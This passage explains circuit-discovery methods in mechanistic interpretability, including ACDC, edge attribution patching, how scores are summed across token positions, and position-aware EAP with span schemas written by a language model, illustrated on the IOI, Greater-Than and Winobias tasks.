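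Before running a large experiment, a researcher can check a map with little compute by patching before the first layer and reading the prompt this effectively produces. Copying "000" to its interpolated partner turns "OPTION: $900 in ten years" into "OPTION: $900 000 ten years", which exposes the mistake. The role-based map gives "OPTION: $000 in ten years". The token is now in the right place, but the amount is still wrong, because one token can't carry a three-token number until the model has combined its parts. A map can pair the right tokens and still fail in the early layers.

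## Summing effects over all positions

A researcher who only wants to know which components matter can sum each component's effects over all positions to get a single score. The researcher then doesn't need to match positions across examples, because the scores aren't broken down by position. A circuit built from such scores is position-agnostic, meaning that it includes a component, or a connection between two components, at every token or at none. Haklay and colleagues describe summing over positions as a common workaround in automatic circuit discovery, in which an algorithm searches for the circuit.

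### From testing one edge at a time to scoring all of them

Each component in a transformer reads the sum of everything that earlier components have written at the same position. An edge is one term of that sum, the contribution of one earlier component to the input of a later one. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, count about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small when positions are ignored. Their algorithm, ACDC, searches through them one at a time:

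1. Start with the full model as the circuit, and visit its components in order from the output back to the input.
2. For each edge into the current component, replace the value on that edge with its value from the corrupted prompt. Run the model and measure the KL divergence between its output and that of the full model.
3. If removing the edge raises the divergence by less than a set threshold, drop it for good. Otherwise, put it back.

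With a threshold of 0.01, ACDC would remove an edge if doing so raised the divergence from 0.050 to 0.053, but keep it if the divergence rose to 0.070 (invented numbers). On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

ACDC can take positions into account. Conmy and colleagues list splitting the model by token position among the choices a researcher makes before the search. But every test of an edge needs its own patched run, and positions multiply the edges. Haklay and colleagues count about 593,000 edges in GPT-2 small for an average IOI prompt with the indirect object first, and 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B. (These totals include attention edges between positions.)

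Attribution patching estimates the effect of every patch from gradients, so it doesn't need a separate run for each one. Nanda described the method in *Attribution Patching*. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) used it to score edges and called this edge attribution patching (EAP).

The derivation is short. Let L be the logit difference on the clean prompt, and let e be the vector on one edge. If e changes by a small amount δ, calculus gives the resulting change in L as approximately δ · ∂L/∂e, the dot product of the change and the gradient. Patching the edge changes e from its clean value to its corrupted value, so

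L(patched) − L(clean) ≈ (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

Suppose the vector on an edge has only two entries, (1.0, 0.5) in the clean run and (0.2, 0.9) in the corrupted run, and the gradient is (2.0, −1.0). The difference is (−0.8, 0.4), and the score is −1.6 − 0.4 = −2.0. EAP therefore predicts that patching this edge would lower the logit difference by 2.0.

One forward pass on each prompt gives the activations, and one backward pass on the clean prompt gives all the gradients. One backward pass is enough because a component's input is a sum. A small change to any term has the same effect as making the same change to the total, so all the edges into a component share one gradient.

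Nanda estimates that patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 attention heads at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs, while attribution patching takes about as much compute as four runs, a 30,000-fold difference. Nanda calls the comparison somewhat unfair, since a sensible researcher would first patch each head at all positions at once and then split only the important heads by position.

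The published ACDC algorithm tests each edge once, so the number of runs it needs should grow roughly quadratically with the number of components. That is slower than the exponential growth Syed and colleagues describe, but still impractical for a large model.

To build a circuit, Syed and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge's score, average it over the prompt pairs, and keep the edges with the highest averages. On two of three tasks, this method matched the circuits found by hand better than ACDC did.

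The individual scores are less reliable than this result suggests. On the Python documentation task, Syed and colleagues found that EAP's scores were only weakly related to the effects of real patches (R² = 0.27). They also concluded that EAP overestimated effects by about a factor of two. The outliers they examined all involved edges from the model's embeddings, the vectors for tokens and positions that enter the first layer. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP kept improved the match with the known circuit.

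A later variant, EAP with integrated gradients, is meant to improve the approximation by taking the gradient at several points between the clean and corrupted values instead of at one end. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* uses this variant for all its circuits.

### Why the two prompts must still match

The derivation above treats an edge as one vector, but an edge carries a separate vector at each position. Let a_i be the earlier component's output at position i in the clean run, a′_i its output at position i in the corrupted run, and g_i the gradient for the later component's input at position i. The score of the edge for the whole prompt is

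score = Σ_i (a′_i − a_i) · g_i

As Nanda points out, the estimate is linear, so the score for patching all positions at once is the sum of the scores for each position. Each pair of prompts then contributes a single number, so summing removes the need for dataset alignment.

It doesn't remove the need for pair alignment, because the subtraction inside the brackets happens position by position, before the sum. Suppose that a component writes 3 at "Mary" and 0 everywhere else, and that the corrupted prompt differs from the clean one only by an extra "So" at the start. The component does exactly the same thing in both runs, so its score should be 0. With invented gradients, the formula gives:

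| Position | Clean output | Corrupted output | Gradient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 ("Mary") | 0 ("when") | 1.0 | −3.0 |
| 3 | 0 ("and") | 3 ("Mary") | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| All others | 0 | 0 | any | 0 |

The total is −4.5, and all of it comes from the shift. If the software pads the shorter prompt to match the longer one, it raises no error. The final result doesn't include positions, so nobody reading the list of important edges would notice that the activation at "Mary" had been subtracted from the activation at "when".

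Rearranging the formula shows where alignment comes in:

score = Σ_i a′_i · g_i − Σ_i a_i · g_i

The second sum uses only the clean prompt. The first combines corrupted activations with clean gradients, so it makes sense only if position i has the same role in both prompts. Changing the baseline changes this first sum:

| Baseline | First sum | What must match |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted prompt | Σ_i a′_i · g_i | The clean and corrupted prompts, position by position |
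| Separate mean m_i for each position | Σ_i m_i · g_i | The reference prompts and the clean prompt, position by position |
| One mean m over all positions | m · Σ_i g_i | Nothing |
| Zero | 0 | Nothing |

Summing over positions requires no alignment if the baseline is zero or a single mean pooled over positions. But a head's average output over names, commas and verbs may be unlike anything it outputs at a name, and zero may be even further from its normal range.

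### Keeping positions for templates only

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used both approaches in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, depending on the data. Their circuits consist of features, which are directions that a sparse autoencoder learns in a model's activations, instead of whole heads and MLPs. They worked with Pythia-70M, a very small language model.

Marks and colleagues used templated data to study how the model makes a verb agree with its subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", the next word should be "does" because "athlete" is singular, although "managers" is plural and closer. The corrupted prompt changes only whether the subject is singular or plural. Because each position has the same role in every example, they treated the same feature at two positions as two separate nodes and averaged each node's effect over the examples.

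Keeping a separate score for each position made it possible to trace how information moves through the sentence. Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural. Others detect the boundary of the clause that follows it and help carry the subject's number to the end of that clause, where the model uses it to choose the verb. Summing the scores over positions would still identify these features, but the circuit wouldn't show this movement.

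Marks and colleagues also used data without templates or matched pairs. Some of it was text used to train a classifier to predict people's professions, and some came from thousands of model behaviours found by automatic clustering. For this data, they estimated the effect of setting each feature to zero on a single input. They summed the effects over positions and then averaged over inputs, so each feature appears once in the circuit.

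This combination removes both alignment requirements. Zero is also a more natural baseline for features than for heads. A sparse autoencoder leaves most features at zero on any given token, so zero means the feature is absent.

### Cancellation and overestimation

Haklay and colleagues identify two ways in which summing can misrank edges. One is cancellation. If patching an edge raises the logit difference at one position and lowers it at another, the two scores offset each other. Their illustration uses three edges and two positions. (The letters are added here, as is the column of absolute values.)

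| Edge | Position 1 | Position 2 | Sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −100 | 0 | 200 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| C | −10 | 12 | 2 | 22 |

Edge A has by far the largest effects, but they sum to 0, so it ranks last. A circuit built from the sums would include B, which has almost no effect, before A.

The other error is overestimation, in which an edge with small effects at many positions outranks an edge with one large effect:

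| Edge | Position 1 | Position 2 | Sum | Largest absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| F | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Edge D has the largest single effect but the smallest sum. Longer prompts make this problem worse. An edge that scores 0.1 at each of 40 positions totals 4, more than an edge that scores 3 only at the token where the model makes its decision.

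Taking absolute values before summing prevents cancellation, but it makes overestimation worse. If an edge's 40 scores are just noise, half of them 0.1 and half −0.1, they sum to 0, while their absolute values sum to 4.

Cancellation is arguably not an error. The signed sum is the correct first-order estimate of the effect of patching an edge at every position at once, and patching edge A everywhere would, to first order, change nothing. A position-agnostic circuit includes or excludes an edge at all positions, so the signed sum measures the effect relevant to such a circuit. But readers who see that A is missing from the circuit will probably conclude that it doesn't affect the answer, when it has a strong effect at two positions.

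To find out how often this matters, Haklay and colleagues scored the edges of GPT-2 small on the IOI task with EAP and ranked them in three ways:

- Reference ranking: take the absolute value of every score, then sum over positions and examples.
- Ranking affected by cancellation: sum the signed scores over positions, take the absolute value for each example, then sum over examples.
- Ranking by largest effect: take the largest absolute score at any position in each example, then sum over examples.

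The reference and the ranking affected by cancellation differ only in when they take absolute values, so comparing them isolates cancellation. Comparing the reference with the ranking by largest effect isolates overestimation, because only the reference adds up effects from many positions. For each comparison, Haklay and colleagues calculated the share of one ranking's top edges that was missing from the other's.

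Two rankings would differ a little even if the method of combining positions had no effect, because each depends on the sample of examples. As a control, Haklay and colleagues measured this variation by applying the same method to three subsets of the data and comparing the resulting rankings.

| Edges compared | Cancellation | Its control | Overestimation | Its control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
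| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

In the top 1%, about one edge in six changes with the method, compared with about one in 26 when only the sample changes. If the ranking covers the roughly 32,000 edges that Conmy and colleagues count, the top 1% is about 320 edges, and about 55 of them depend on how the researcher handles positions. The order changes too. In the top 1%, the rank correlation between the reference and the ranking affected by cancellation is 0.760, compared with 0.985 in the control.

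These figures show that the choice of method matters more than sampling noise, at least for this model and task. They don't show which ranking is right, because all three depend on EAP's estimates, and actual patching might produce a different ranking from all of them. The two lists also share more than 80% of their top edges, so a position-agnostic ranking may still be useful on IOI. Patching the 55 or so edges on which the rankings differ would be a useful check, and would take only a few dozen extra runs per prompt pair if done on whole edges.

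Cancellation can also happen between examples. Marks and colleagues average signed effects, so a feature that helps in half the examples and hurts equally in the other half has an average effect near zero. Syed and colleagues avoid this by taking absolute values before averaging. Haklay and colleagues credit Kramár and colleagues with noticing cancellation between examples, and add that it also occurs within a single example.

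### Testing a circuit with and without positions

Positions also matter when a researcher tests whether a finished circuit is faithful. The researcher ablates everything outside the circuit, and what counts as outside depends on whether the circuit specifies positions.

The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues includes the name movers at END but not at "store". A position-specific test therefore ablates a name mover's output at "store" and leaves its output at END intact. A test that doesn't distinguish positions leaves the name mover's output intact at every token and ablates heads outside the circuit at every token.

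Miller and colleagues found that the seven earlier studies they compared had made different choices here, and that no two of the studies used the same procedure overall:

| Study | What it patched | Token positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias in GPT-2 (Vig and colleagues) | Nodes | All |
| Factual recall (Meng and colleagues) | Nodes | Specific |
| IOI (Wang and colleagues) | Paths to find the circuit, nodes to test it | Specific |
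| ACDC (Conmy and colleagues) | Edges | All |
| Greater-Than | Paths | All |
| Python documentation | Nodes | Specific to find the circuit, all to test it |
| Which sport a named player plays | Paths | Specific |

Miller and colleagues then tested the IOI circuit again in several ways. Ignoring positions consistently gave lower faithfulness scores than using the positions that the circuit specifies, even though a circuit that keeps its heads at every position keeps more of the model. The cause may be the heads in the circuit that work against the right answer. Syed and colleagues note, for example, that ablating the edges of the "negative name movers" raises the logit difference. If heads like these also act at other positions, leaving them intact there could lower the score, though Miller and colleagues don't test this.

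Wang and colleagues got their faithfulness score of 87% by replacing node outputs with means at specific positions. Miller and colleagues think a test that ablates edges instead of nodes, also at specific positions, best represents Wang and colleagues' hypothesis. The median score on that test was well above 100%, which means that the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Miller and colleagues reasonably find this concerning, because the circuit has presumably left out something that normally weakens that preference.

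The circuit for completing Python documentation raises the opposite concern, that ignoring positions in a test can give a circuit credit for computation it doesn't specify. This circuit was defined at specific positions but originally tested without them. When Miller and colleagues tested it at the specified positions, its scores fell so much that they concluded it does significant computation at tokens it doesn't list.

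Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit as it was specified, so a circuit defined at particular positions should be tested at those positions. By the same logic, a position-agnostic circuit should be tested with its edges intact at every position, but that test can't show where in the prompt the edges matter.

Averaging over prompts also hides variation. When the IOI circuit was tested at its specified positions, the middle half of the scores on individual prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Scores far above 100% can offset scores below zero, so a good average may describe few of the individual prompts.

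### When one score per component is enough

Summing loses nothing if a component acts at only one position, since the sum then equals that position's score. The choice of corrupted prompt can also limit how many positions contribute. In the IOI pair that swaps the second "John" for "Mary", the aligned clean and corrupted prompts first differ at position 10. Activations at positions 1 to 9 are identical in both runs because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so these nine contribute exactly 0 to the sum. At most five of the fourteen positions can then have effects that cancel or add up. If the corrupted prompt has three new names, thirteen positions can contribute.

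A single score also suits questions that aren't about position. Removing a feature completely, for example, doesn't require knowing at which tokens it was active. Marks and colleagues wanted to fix the profession classifier, which had learned to rely on gender because gender perfectly predicted profession in its training data. They found the features that influenced the classifier, and a person judged which ones were irrelevant to profession. Ablating those features raised accuracy on profession in balanced data from 61.9% to 88.5% and lowered accuracy on gender from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

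Nanda regards attribution patching mainly as a way to generate hypotheses, which are then checked with real patches. These checks can rule out a component flagged by mistake, but they won't find an important one that was missed. Cancellation can cause such misses, so it is the more serious error in a first search. It would therefore make sense to rank by absolute values there, even though this inflates edges with many small effects.

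Attribution patching computes a score at every position before adding them up, so researchers can check whether summing is safe with almost no extra computation. They can rank edges by the signed sum, the sum of absolute values and the largest absolute value, then compare the three rankings. If the rankings largely agree, the simplest one is enough. An edge that ranks high on only one is a good candidate for actual patching at separate positions.

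In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads read at S2 and write at END. A position-agnostic circuit, which gives each component one score, can include these heads without showing that their function depends on a connection between those two tokens.

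## Grouping tokens into labelled spans

Haklay and colleagues' position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) gives every component a separate node at each token position and allows edges between positions as well as within one. If prompts differ in length, the method groups their tokens into labelled spans and averages the scores span by span.

Earlier automatic methods distinguished token positions only on templated prompts, as Marks and colleagues did for their feature circuits. Haklay and colleagues note that AtP*, a variant of attribution patching by Kramár and colleagues, was also limited to templated prompts and scored components without building circuits from them.

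### Scoring an edge between two positions

The usual attribution formula multiplies the change in one component's output by the gradient at a later component's input. This works only if both components are at the same position, where the later one reads what the earlier one wrote. To get from the second "John" at position 10 to the final "to" at position 14, information has to pass through an attention head. The head uses three vectors to move it:

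- The query comes from the state at position 14 and determines what the head looks for.
- The key comes from the state at position 10 and determines how well that position matches the query.
- The value also comes from the state at position 10 and is what the head copies if it attends there.

For a head at position t, with queries and keys of length d, the calculation is

output(t) = W · (a₁v₁ + … + a_t v_t), where (a₁, …, a_t) = softmax(q_t·k₁/√d, …, q_t·k_t/√d)

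The softmax turns the match scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and the matrix W converts the result into a vector that later components can use.

A change to any of the three vectors can change the head's output, for different reasons. PEAP therefore gives each head three edges for every pair of positions t′ ≤ t. To score an edge, it recomputes the head's output at t with one vector taken from the corrupted run:

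- For the value edge, it replaces v_t′ and leaves the attention weights alone.
- For the key edge, it replaces k_t′. This changes one match score and, through the softmax, all the weights.
- For the query edge, it replaces q_t, but only in the product with k_t′.

The score is then

score ≈ (recomputed output − clean output) · ∂L/∂output

In this invented example, a head at position 3 has values that are single numbers, and the gradient is 0.5. The table gives the scores of the three edges from position 1.

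| Taken from the corrupted run | Attention weights | Values | Output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 5, 1, 0 | 3.3 | (none) |
| Value at position 1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 2, 1, 0 | 1.5 | −0.90 |
| Key at position 1 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 5, 1, 0 | 1.6 | −0.85 |
| Query at position 3, for position 1 only | 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 | 5, 1, 0 | 4.15 | +0.43 |

A single score for the connection would mix the key, query and value effects, which have different meanings. For an S-inhibition head in the IOI task, a large value score from S2 to END would mean that the information copied from S2 matters. Large key or query scores would mean that the head attends to S2 because of something that differs between the two prompts. A previous token head attends one token back in both prompts, so almost all of its effect should appear in the value score.

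The method recomputes the head's output exactly and uses the gradient only to estimate the effect of that output on the rest of the model. When the softmax gives one token 99.9% of a head's attention, a tiny change to that token's key does almost nothing, so the gradient with respect to the key is close to zero. Replacing the key entirely could still send the attention elsewhere, and an estimate that used the gradient all the way back to the key would miss this.

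The recomputation needs only a small calculation for each edge, without another run of the model. A Greater-Than prompt has twelve tokens and so 78 pairs of positions, counting each position with itself. With three edges per pair for each of its 144 heads, GPT-2 small has 33,696 edges of this kind, compared with about 384,000 edges within positions.

### From scores to a circuit

Keeping only the edges with the highest scores can leave disconnected pieces. An edge may score well although nothing in the circuit carries its information to the output. Haklay and colleagues therefore adapted a greedy algorithm from earlier work:

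1. Start with the output node at the last token.
2. Among all edges that lead into a node already in the circuit, add the one with the highest absolute score, together with the node it comes from.
3. Repeat until the circuit has the desired number of edges.
4. Remove every node that has no path back to the token embeddings.

Haklay and colleagues measured the circuit's faithfulness in two ways. Soft faithfulness is the circuit's score on the task divided by the full model's score. Hard faithfulness is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model have the same most likely next token. If the full model prefers "Mary" to "John" by 3.5 logits and the circuit prefers it by 1.0, soft faithfulness is 0.29, but the prompt counts towards hard faithfulness as long as "Mary" is still the top token. They prefer the hard measure because it is closer to the model's behaviour.

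They first compared the method with position-agnostic edge attribution patching on Greater-Than, where the prompts are fully aligned and don't need spans. They used 500 prompts to find the circuits and 500 to test them, and kept only prompts that GPT-2 small completed with a valid year. The position-specific circuits were about as faithful as the position-agnostic ones, with orders of magnitude fewer edges.

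Part of this gain comes from how edges are counted. A position-agnostic edge is present at all twelve tokens, so it presumably counts as twelve edges. The clean and corrupted prompts first differ at position 8, so their activations at positions 1 to 7 are identical, and a position-specific circuit can drop the edge's copies there without effect. If an edge matters at only one position, its count falls from twelve to one. Reductions of more than twelvefold probably come from a better ranking, since an edge's scores at different positions no longer cancel or add up.

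### One position per span

The Greater-Than scores can be averaged position by position because every example has the same twelve roles in the same places. For other datasets, Haklay and colleagues build on partial alignment, but they label the whole prompt instead of a few single tokens. A schema is an ordered list of labelled spans, each covering consecutive tokens. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", "war" could be one span, and in another example "Black Plague" could fill the same span with two tokens.

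The method then searches for the circuit in an abstract graph that has the same components as the model but only one position per span. For GPT-2 small and the nine-span schema that Haklay and colleagues wrote for IOI, this graph has about 307,000 edges, roughly half as many as the full graph for an average prompt.

Each abstract edge stands for a set of token edges. If f_x(e) is the set of edges in example x that run from a token in the first span of e to a token in the last, the score of e is

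score(e) = (1/|D|) · Σ_x Σ_{e′ in f_x(e)} score_x(e′)

where D is the dataset. The inner sum runs over the token edges in one example, and the outer sum averages over the examples.

As a small example, suppose two prompts open with "The war lasted" and "The Black Plague lasted", each word is one token, and the schema has three spans: Article, Event and Verb. The table gives invented scores for the value edges of one attention head.

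| Abstract edge | "The war lasted" | "The Black Plague lasted" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article → Verb | The → lasted: 0.1 | The → lasted: 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Event → Verb | war → lasted: 1.2 | Black → lasted: 0.1; Plague → lasted: 0.9; sum 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Event → Event | war → war: 0.2 | Black → Black: 0.1; Black → Plague: 0.6; Plague → Plague: 0.1; sum 0.8 | 0.5 |

Averaging by position index would combine edges between different words. The edge from position 2 to position 3 is "war → lasted" in one sentence and "Black → Plague" in the other, so their average of 0.9 does not describe either edge.

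An edge that doesn't involve attention, such as one from an early MLP to a later one, stays within a single token position. In the Event span, such an edge corresponds to one token edge in the "war" sentence and two in the "Black Plague" sentence, one at each token.

To test the circuit on a particular prompt, the researcher converts each abstract edge back into its token edges and ablates everything else. A circuit that keeps Event → Verb and Event → Event has two token edges in "The war lasted" and five in "The Black Plague lasted". The size of the same abstract circuit therefore varies between examples, and Haklay and colleagues report the average size.

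The choice of spans determines how much information about position the scores keep. A schema with one span per token gives a separate score for each position but requires full alignment. A schema with a single span for the whole prompt sums each component's scores over all positions, much as a position-agnostic method does.

### Schemas written by a language model

Writing a schema by hand takes knowledge of the task and of how the model handles it, and someone has to apply the schema to every prompt. Haklay and colleagues gave both jobs to a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The pipeline works as follows:

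1. Sample three groups of five prompts, and ask Claude to write a schema for each group.
2. Show Claude all fifteen prompts and the three drafts, and ask for one combined schema.
3. Ask Claude to apply the combined schema to each of the fifteen prompts, with up to three attempts per prompt. If it can't do so for at least 80% of them, start again.
4. Apply the schema to every prompt in the dataset, one at a time, and discard the prompts that fail. Accept the run only if at least 90% succeed.

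A program checks that each attempt keeps the schema's spans in order, with none missing or added, and puts every token in exactly one span. A span may be empty only after several attempts to fill it have failed. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o didn't meet the thresholds.

Haklay and colleagues show Claude how to apply a schema with a prompt that divides "While Jason and Crystal were commuting to the hospital, Jason gave a kiss to" into eight spans. The "Primary Subjects" span contains "Jason and Crystal". This division is sensible, but it puts the repeated name, Jason, and the correct answer, Crystal, in the same span, although GPT-2 small has to tell them apart to solve the task.

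To make the schemas fit the model under study, Haklay and colleagues added a saliency mask, which marks the tokens that most influence that model's answer. For each token t with embedding e_t, they multiply the embedding by the gradient of the task measure M, entry by entry, and take the length of the resulting vector:

s(t) = ‖e_t · ∂M/∂e_t‖

They then apply a softmax to the scores of all n tokens in the prompt and mark each token whose share exceeds 1/n. For example, if five tokens have scores of 0.2, 2.0, 0.1, 1.5 and 0.3, their shares are about 0.08, 0.48, 0.07, 0.29 and 0.09. The threshold is 0.2, so the mask marks the second and fourth tokens. They give Claude the masks and the sample prompts, and tell it to give a token its own span if the masks mark it in many examples.

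The softmax makes the mask depend on the scale of M. If every score in this example were ten times as large, the second token would get more than 99% of the total, and the mask would leave out the fourth. Measuring the same preference in different units could therefore change the schema.

Haklay and colleagues also tried marking tokens by patching their embeddings or by adding up attribution scores for all components at a position. Both led to similar schemas. They chose the gradient because, unlike the other two, it doesn't need a set of reference prompts.

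The pipeline often needed more than one attempt. Haklay and colleagues ran it three times for each combination of model, task and method (42 runs in total) and used the run with the most valid prompts. In 14 of the 42 runs, fewer than 90% of the prompts were valid, and in the worst run only 48.1% were. All six Greater-Than runs reached 90%, but that task is easy because its wording is fixed.

A valid division into spans can still be wrong, so a person also applied Claude's schemas to each template, and Haklay and colleagues counted how many spans matched. In the runs they used, agreement ranged from 81.5% to 100%. For GPT-2 small on IOI sentences with the indirect object first, the mask-guided schema was valid on 98.7% of prompts, but only 86.8% of its spans matched the person's. With ten spans per prompt, about 1.3 would differ. One misplaced boundary changes the spans on both sides of it,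 so this may mean one misplaced boundary in about two out of three prompts. They kept prompts with these errors because a program can't detect them in a new dataset.

### Three tasks and two models

Haklay and colleagues tested the whole method on three tasks, with 500 prompts for finding the circuits and another 500 for evaluating them.

| Task | Models | Baseline | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small, Llama-3-8B | The same sentence with three unrelated names | Logit difference between the two names |
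| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | The same sentence with a start year ending in 01 | Probability of valid years minus probability of invalid ones |
| Winobias | Llama-3-8B | Mean over 16 prompts | Logit difference between the correct and the biased profession |

Winobias is a benchmark for gender bias in pronoun resolution. One prompt begins "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", and Haklay and colleagues added "The pronoun she refers to the" for the model to complete. The correct answer is the doctor, but Llama-3-8B gave the stereotypical profession for 64.8% of prompts of this type and the correct one for 34.5%. When the two professions were swapped so that the correct answer matched the stereotype, the model was right 81.6% of the time. The circuits are for the prompts on which the model gave the biased answer.

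For this task, any single corrupted prompt would isolate only part of the mechanism. Changing "he" to "she", for example, would pick out components that handle gender but miss much of how the model determines whom the pronoun refers to. Haklay and colleagues instead averaged over prompts with both pronouns and both arrangements of the professions.

In every comparison in the paper, position-specific circuits reached high hard faithfulness at much smaller sizes than position-agnostic ones. The paper also compared schemas written by people, by Claude alone, and by Claude with the saliency masks. It concludes that Claude's schemas work well, that the masks improve them significantly, and that the mask-guided schemas are about as good as the human ones.

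The evidence for using masks depends on the task. They helped consistently on Winobias. On IOI with Llama-3-8B, Claude's schemas did slightly better than the human one in the main results. Haklay and colleagues suggest that a schema designed for GPT-2 small may not suit a larger model. But across all three trials, they found no significant difference between the three kinds of schema for Llama-3-8B, so Claude's small lead may be due to chance. Schemas outperformed position-agnostic circuits in every trial.

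### Four digits in one span

On the Greater-Than task, the schema Claude wrote without masks put all four digits of the start year into one span, while the human and mask-guided schemas separated the first two digits from the last two. The single-span schema gave circuits that were less faithful at small sizes and more faithful at larger ones.

The disadvantage at small sizes arises because only the last two digits of "1741" change between the two prompts. Position 7 holds the first two digits, so an edge within it has a score of exactly 0.

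If the year is a single span, each edge within it stands for two token edges, one at "17" and one at "41". Its total score is the same as for "41" alone, but it counts twice towards the circuit's size, as does a value edge from the year to the last token. About half of a small circuit's edges at the start year are therefore on a token that can't affect the result.

The coarser schema's advantage at larger circuit sizes is harder to explain. The human schema for this task has one span for each of the twelve tokens, so it can reproduce any circuit that a coarser schema allows, and its best possible circuit is at least as good at every size. If the coarser schema did better in practice, either the greedy algorithm chose worse edges under the human schema, perhaps because the scores are approximations, or the difference is noise.

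The Winobias results depend on circuit size in another way. As the circuit grew, soft faithfulness fell sharply at first and then rose. The full model prefers the biased profession, so its logit difference is negative. If the full model scores −1.5 and a small circuit scores +0.6 (invented numbers), soft faithfulness is −0.4, which means the circuit prefers the correct answer. Small circuits often gave the correct answer, and larger ones increasingly gave the biased one. The effect was stronger when positions were kept separate. Haklay and colleagues suggest that some components support both answers, but they didn't investigate which ones.

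### No standard for a good schema

Haklay and colleagues say that a schema should be faithful to the model and meaningful to people. Their experiments mainly measure the size and faithfulness of the resulting circuits, which doesn't show which schema is right. They write that there is no single gold standard for schemas and that it is unclear which kinds will work best.

Finer schemas also tend to score better on circuit size and faithfulness, because splitting a span never rules out a circuit that was possible before. But a very fine schema can describe the task poorly and will fit fewer prompts, so people still have to decide when a split is worth making.

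Two schemas can also lead to different circuits that don't conflict as accounts of the model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports 75 circuits found with ACDC for a simple copying task in five Pythia models. The circuits differed when the input tokens came from different frequency bands, but also between repeated searches within one band. Even so, edges specific to one band worked broadly for the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. These circuits ignore token positions, so the study doesn't show whether the same is true of position-specific circuits. If it is, a schema that yields a faithful circuit may be only one of several that would.

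Claude's success on these tasks may reflect prior knowledge of them. Researchers had already published analyses of IOI and Greater-Than, and the human schema for Winobias is based on the benchmark's description of its sentences. A later paper co-written by Tal Haklay tests an automated interpretability system on six published circuit analyses and warns that such systems may reproduce published findings from memory or by informed guessing. A model that has read about the indirect object and the repeated subject may well separate them without working out that the distinction matters. Tasks that no one has analysed would be a better test of the pipeline.

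### Spans in the same order

All examples must contain the spans in the same order, because an abstract edge between two spans has a single direction. Haklay and colleagues therefore split the IOI dataset by the order of the names. In Winobias, the correct answer comes first in some sentences and second in others. They separated these cases, and also the four combinations of pronoun and stereotype, which turned 33 pairs of templates into eight datasets.

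*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) also treats the two name orders as separate variants of the IOI task, and compares active and passive sentences as another variant. A passive sentence such as "Mary was given a drink by John" puts the receiver before the giver, so one schema couldn't cover both voices.

One way to avoid the problem is to group tokens by role wherever they occur. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) does this for prompts that list example pairs, with an arrow between the two halves of each pair. It sorts tokens into categories, such as the opening instruction and the last token before each arrow, and combines each feature's effects within a category. The categories don't need to form an ordered sequence, so the prompts can contain any number of pairs. But the tokens just before the arrows all fall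 into one category, so the resulting circuit can't show whether the model treats the first pair differently from the fifth.

Empty spans let a schema cover prompts that lack some part, but they lower the scores of edges that involve those spans. Claude's ten-span schema for IOI includes a "Time Transition" span for words like "afterwards". Four of the five sample prompts contain such a word, and the fifth goes straight from "went to the office" to the next sentence. The formula divides by the number of examples, including those where the span is empty, so an edge from this span that scores 2 in four prompts and is absent from the fifth would average 1.6. A span that occurs in only a tenth of the prompts would almost never be included in the circuit, even if it matters a lot in those prompts.

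### Adding up scores inside a span

The scores inside a span are signed, so they can cancel, which is one of the problems that led Haklay and colleagues to separate positions. Suppose that a head at the last token reads from both names in the "Primary Subjects" span, and that its value edge scores 3.0 for the indirect object and −2.6 for the subject (invented numbers). The abstract edge scores their sum, 0.4, and the circuit may well leave it out. With a span for each name, both edges would rank near the top. Averaging over examples can also cause cancellation, because Haklay and colleagues take the absolute value only when they rank the edges.

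Summing favours long spans, just as it favours edges with small effects at many positions. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) instead averages when converting scores between tokens into scores between sentences. This removes the advantage of long spans but can hide a decisive token. If one token in a twenty-token sentence scores 3 and the others score 0, the average is 0.15.

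The signed sum still works for building circuits, because a circuit has to keep or remove all the token edges in a span together. But researchers can split a span if its signed sum differs greatly from its sum of absolute values.

The scores also depend on the estimation method. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applied PEAP to Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, and compared it with a variant that keeps positions separate but uses layer-wise relevance propagation rules for the backward pass. On Qwen2.5-7B, the two methods shared about 108 to 133 of their top 200 edges, an overlap of 0.37 to 0.50 when shared edges are divided by all edges found by either method.

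The same study reports that circuits for different tasks in Gemma-3-12B overlapped more under the new rules (52–57%) than under PEAP (16–42%), and suggests that the new rules rank edges more consistently. The greater overlap could also mean that the method tends to pick the same edges whatever the task.

### Pairs must still match

A schema removes the need for dataset alignment but not for pair alignment, because the method still compares the two prompts token by token before it sums the scores in each span. If the clean prompt contains "war" and the corrupted prompt contains "Black Plague", the two spans have the same label, but there are two corrupted activations for one clean activation.

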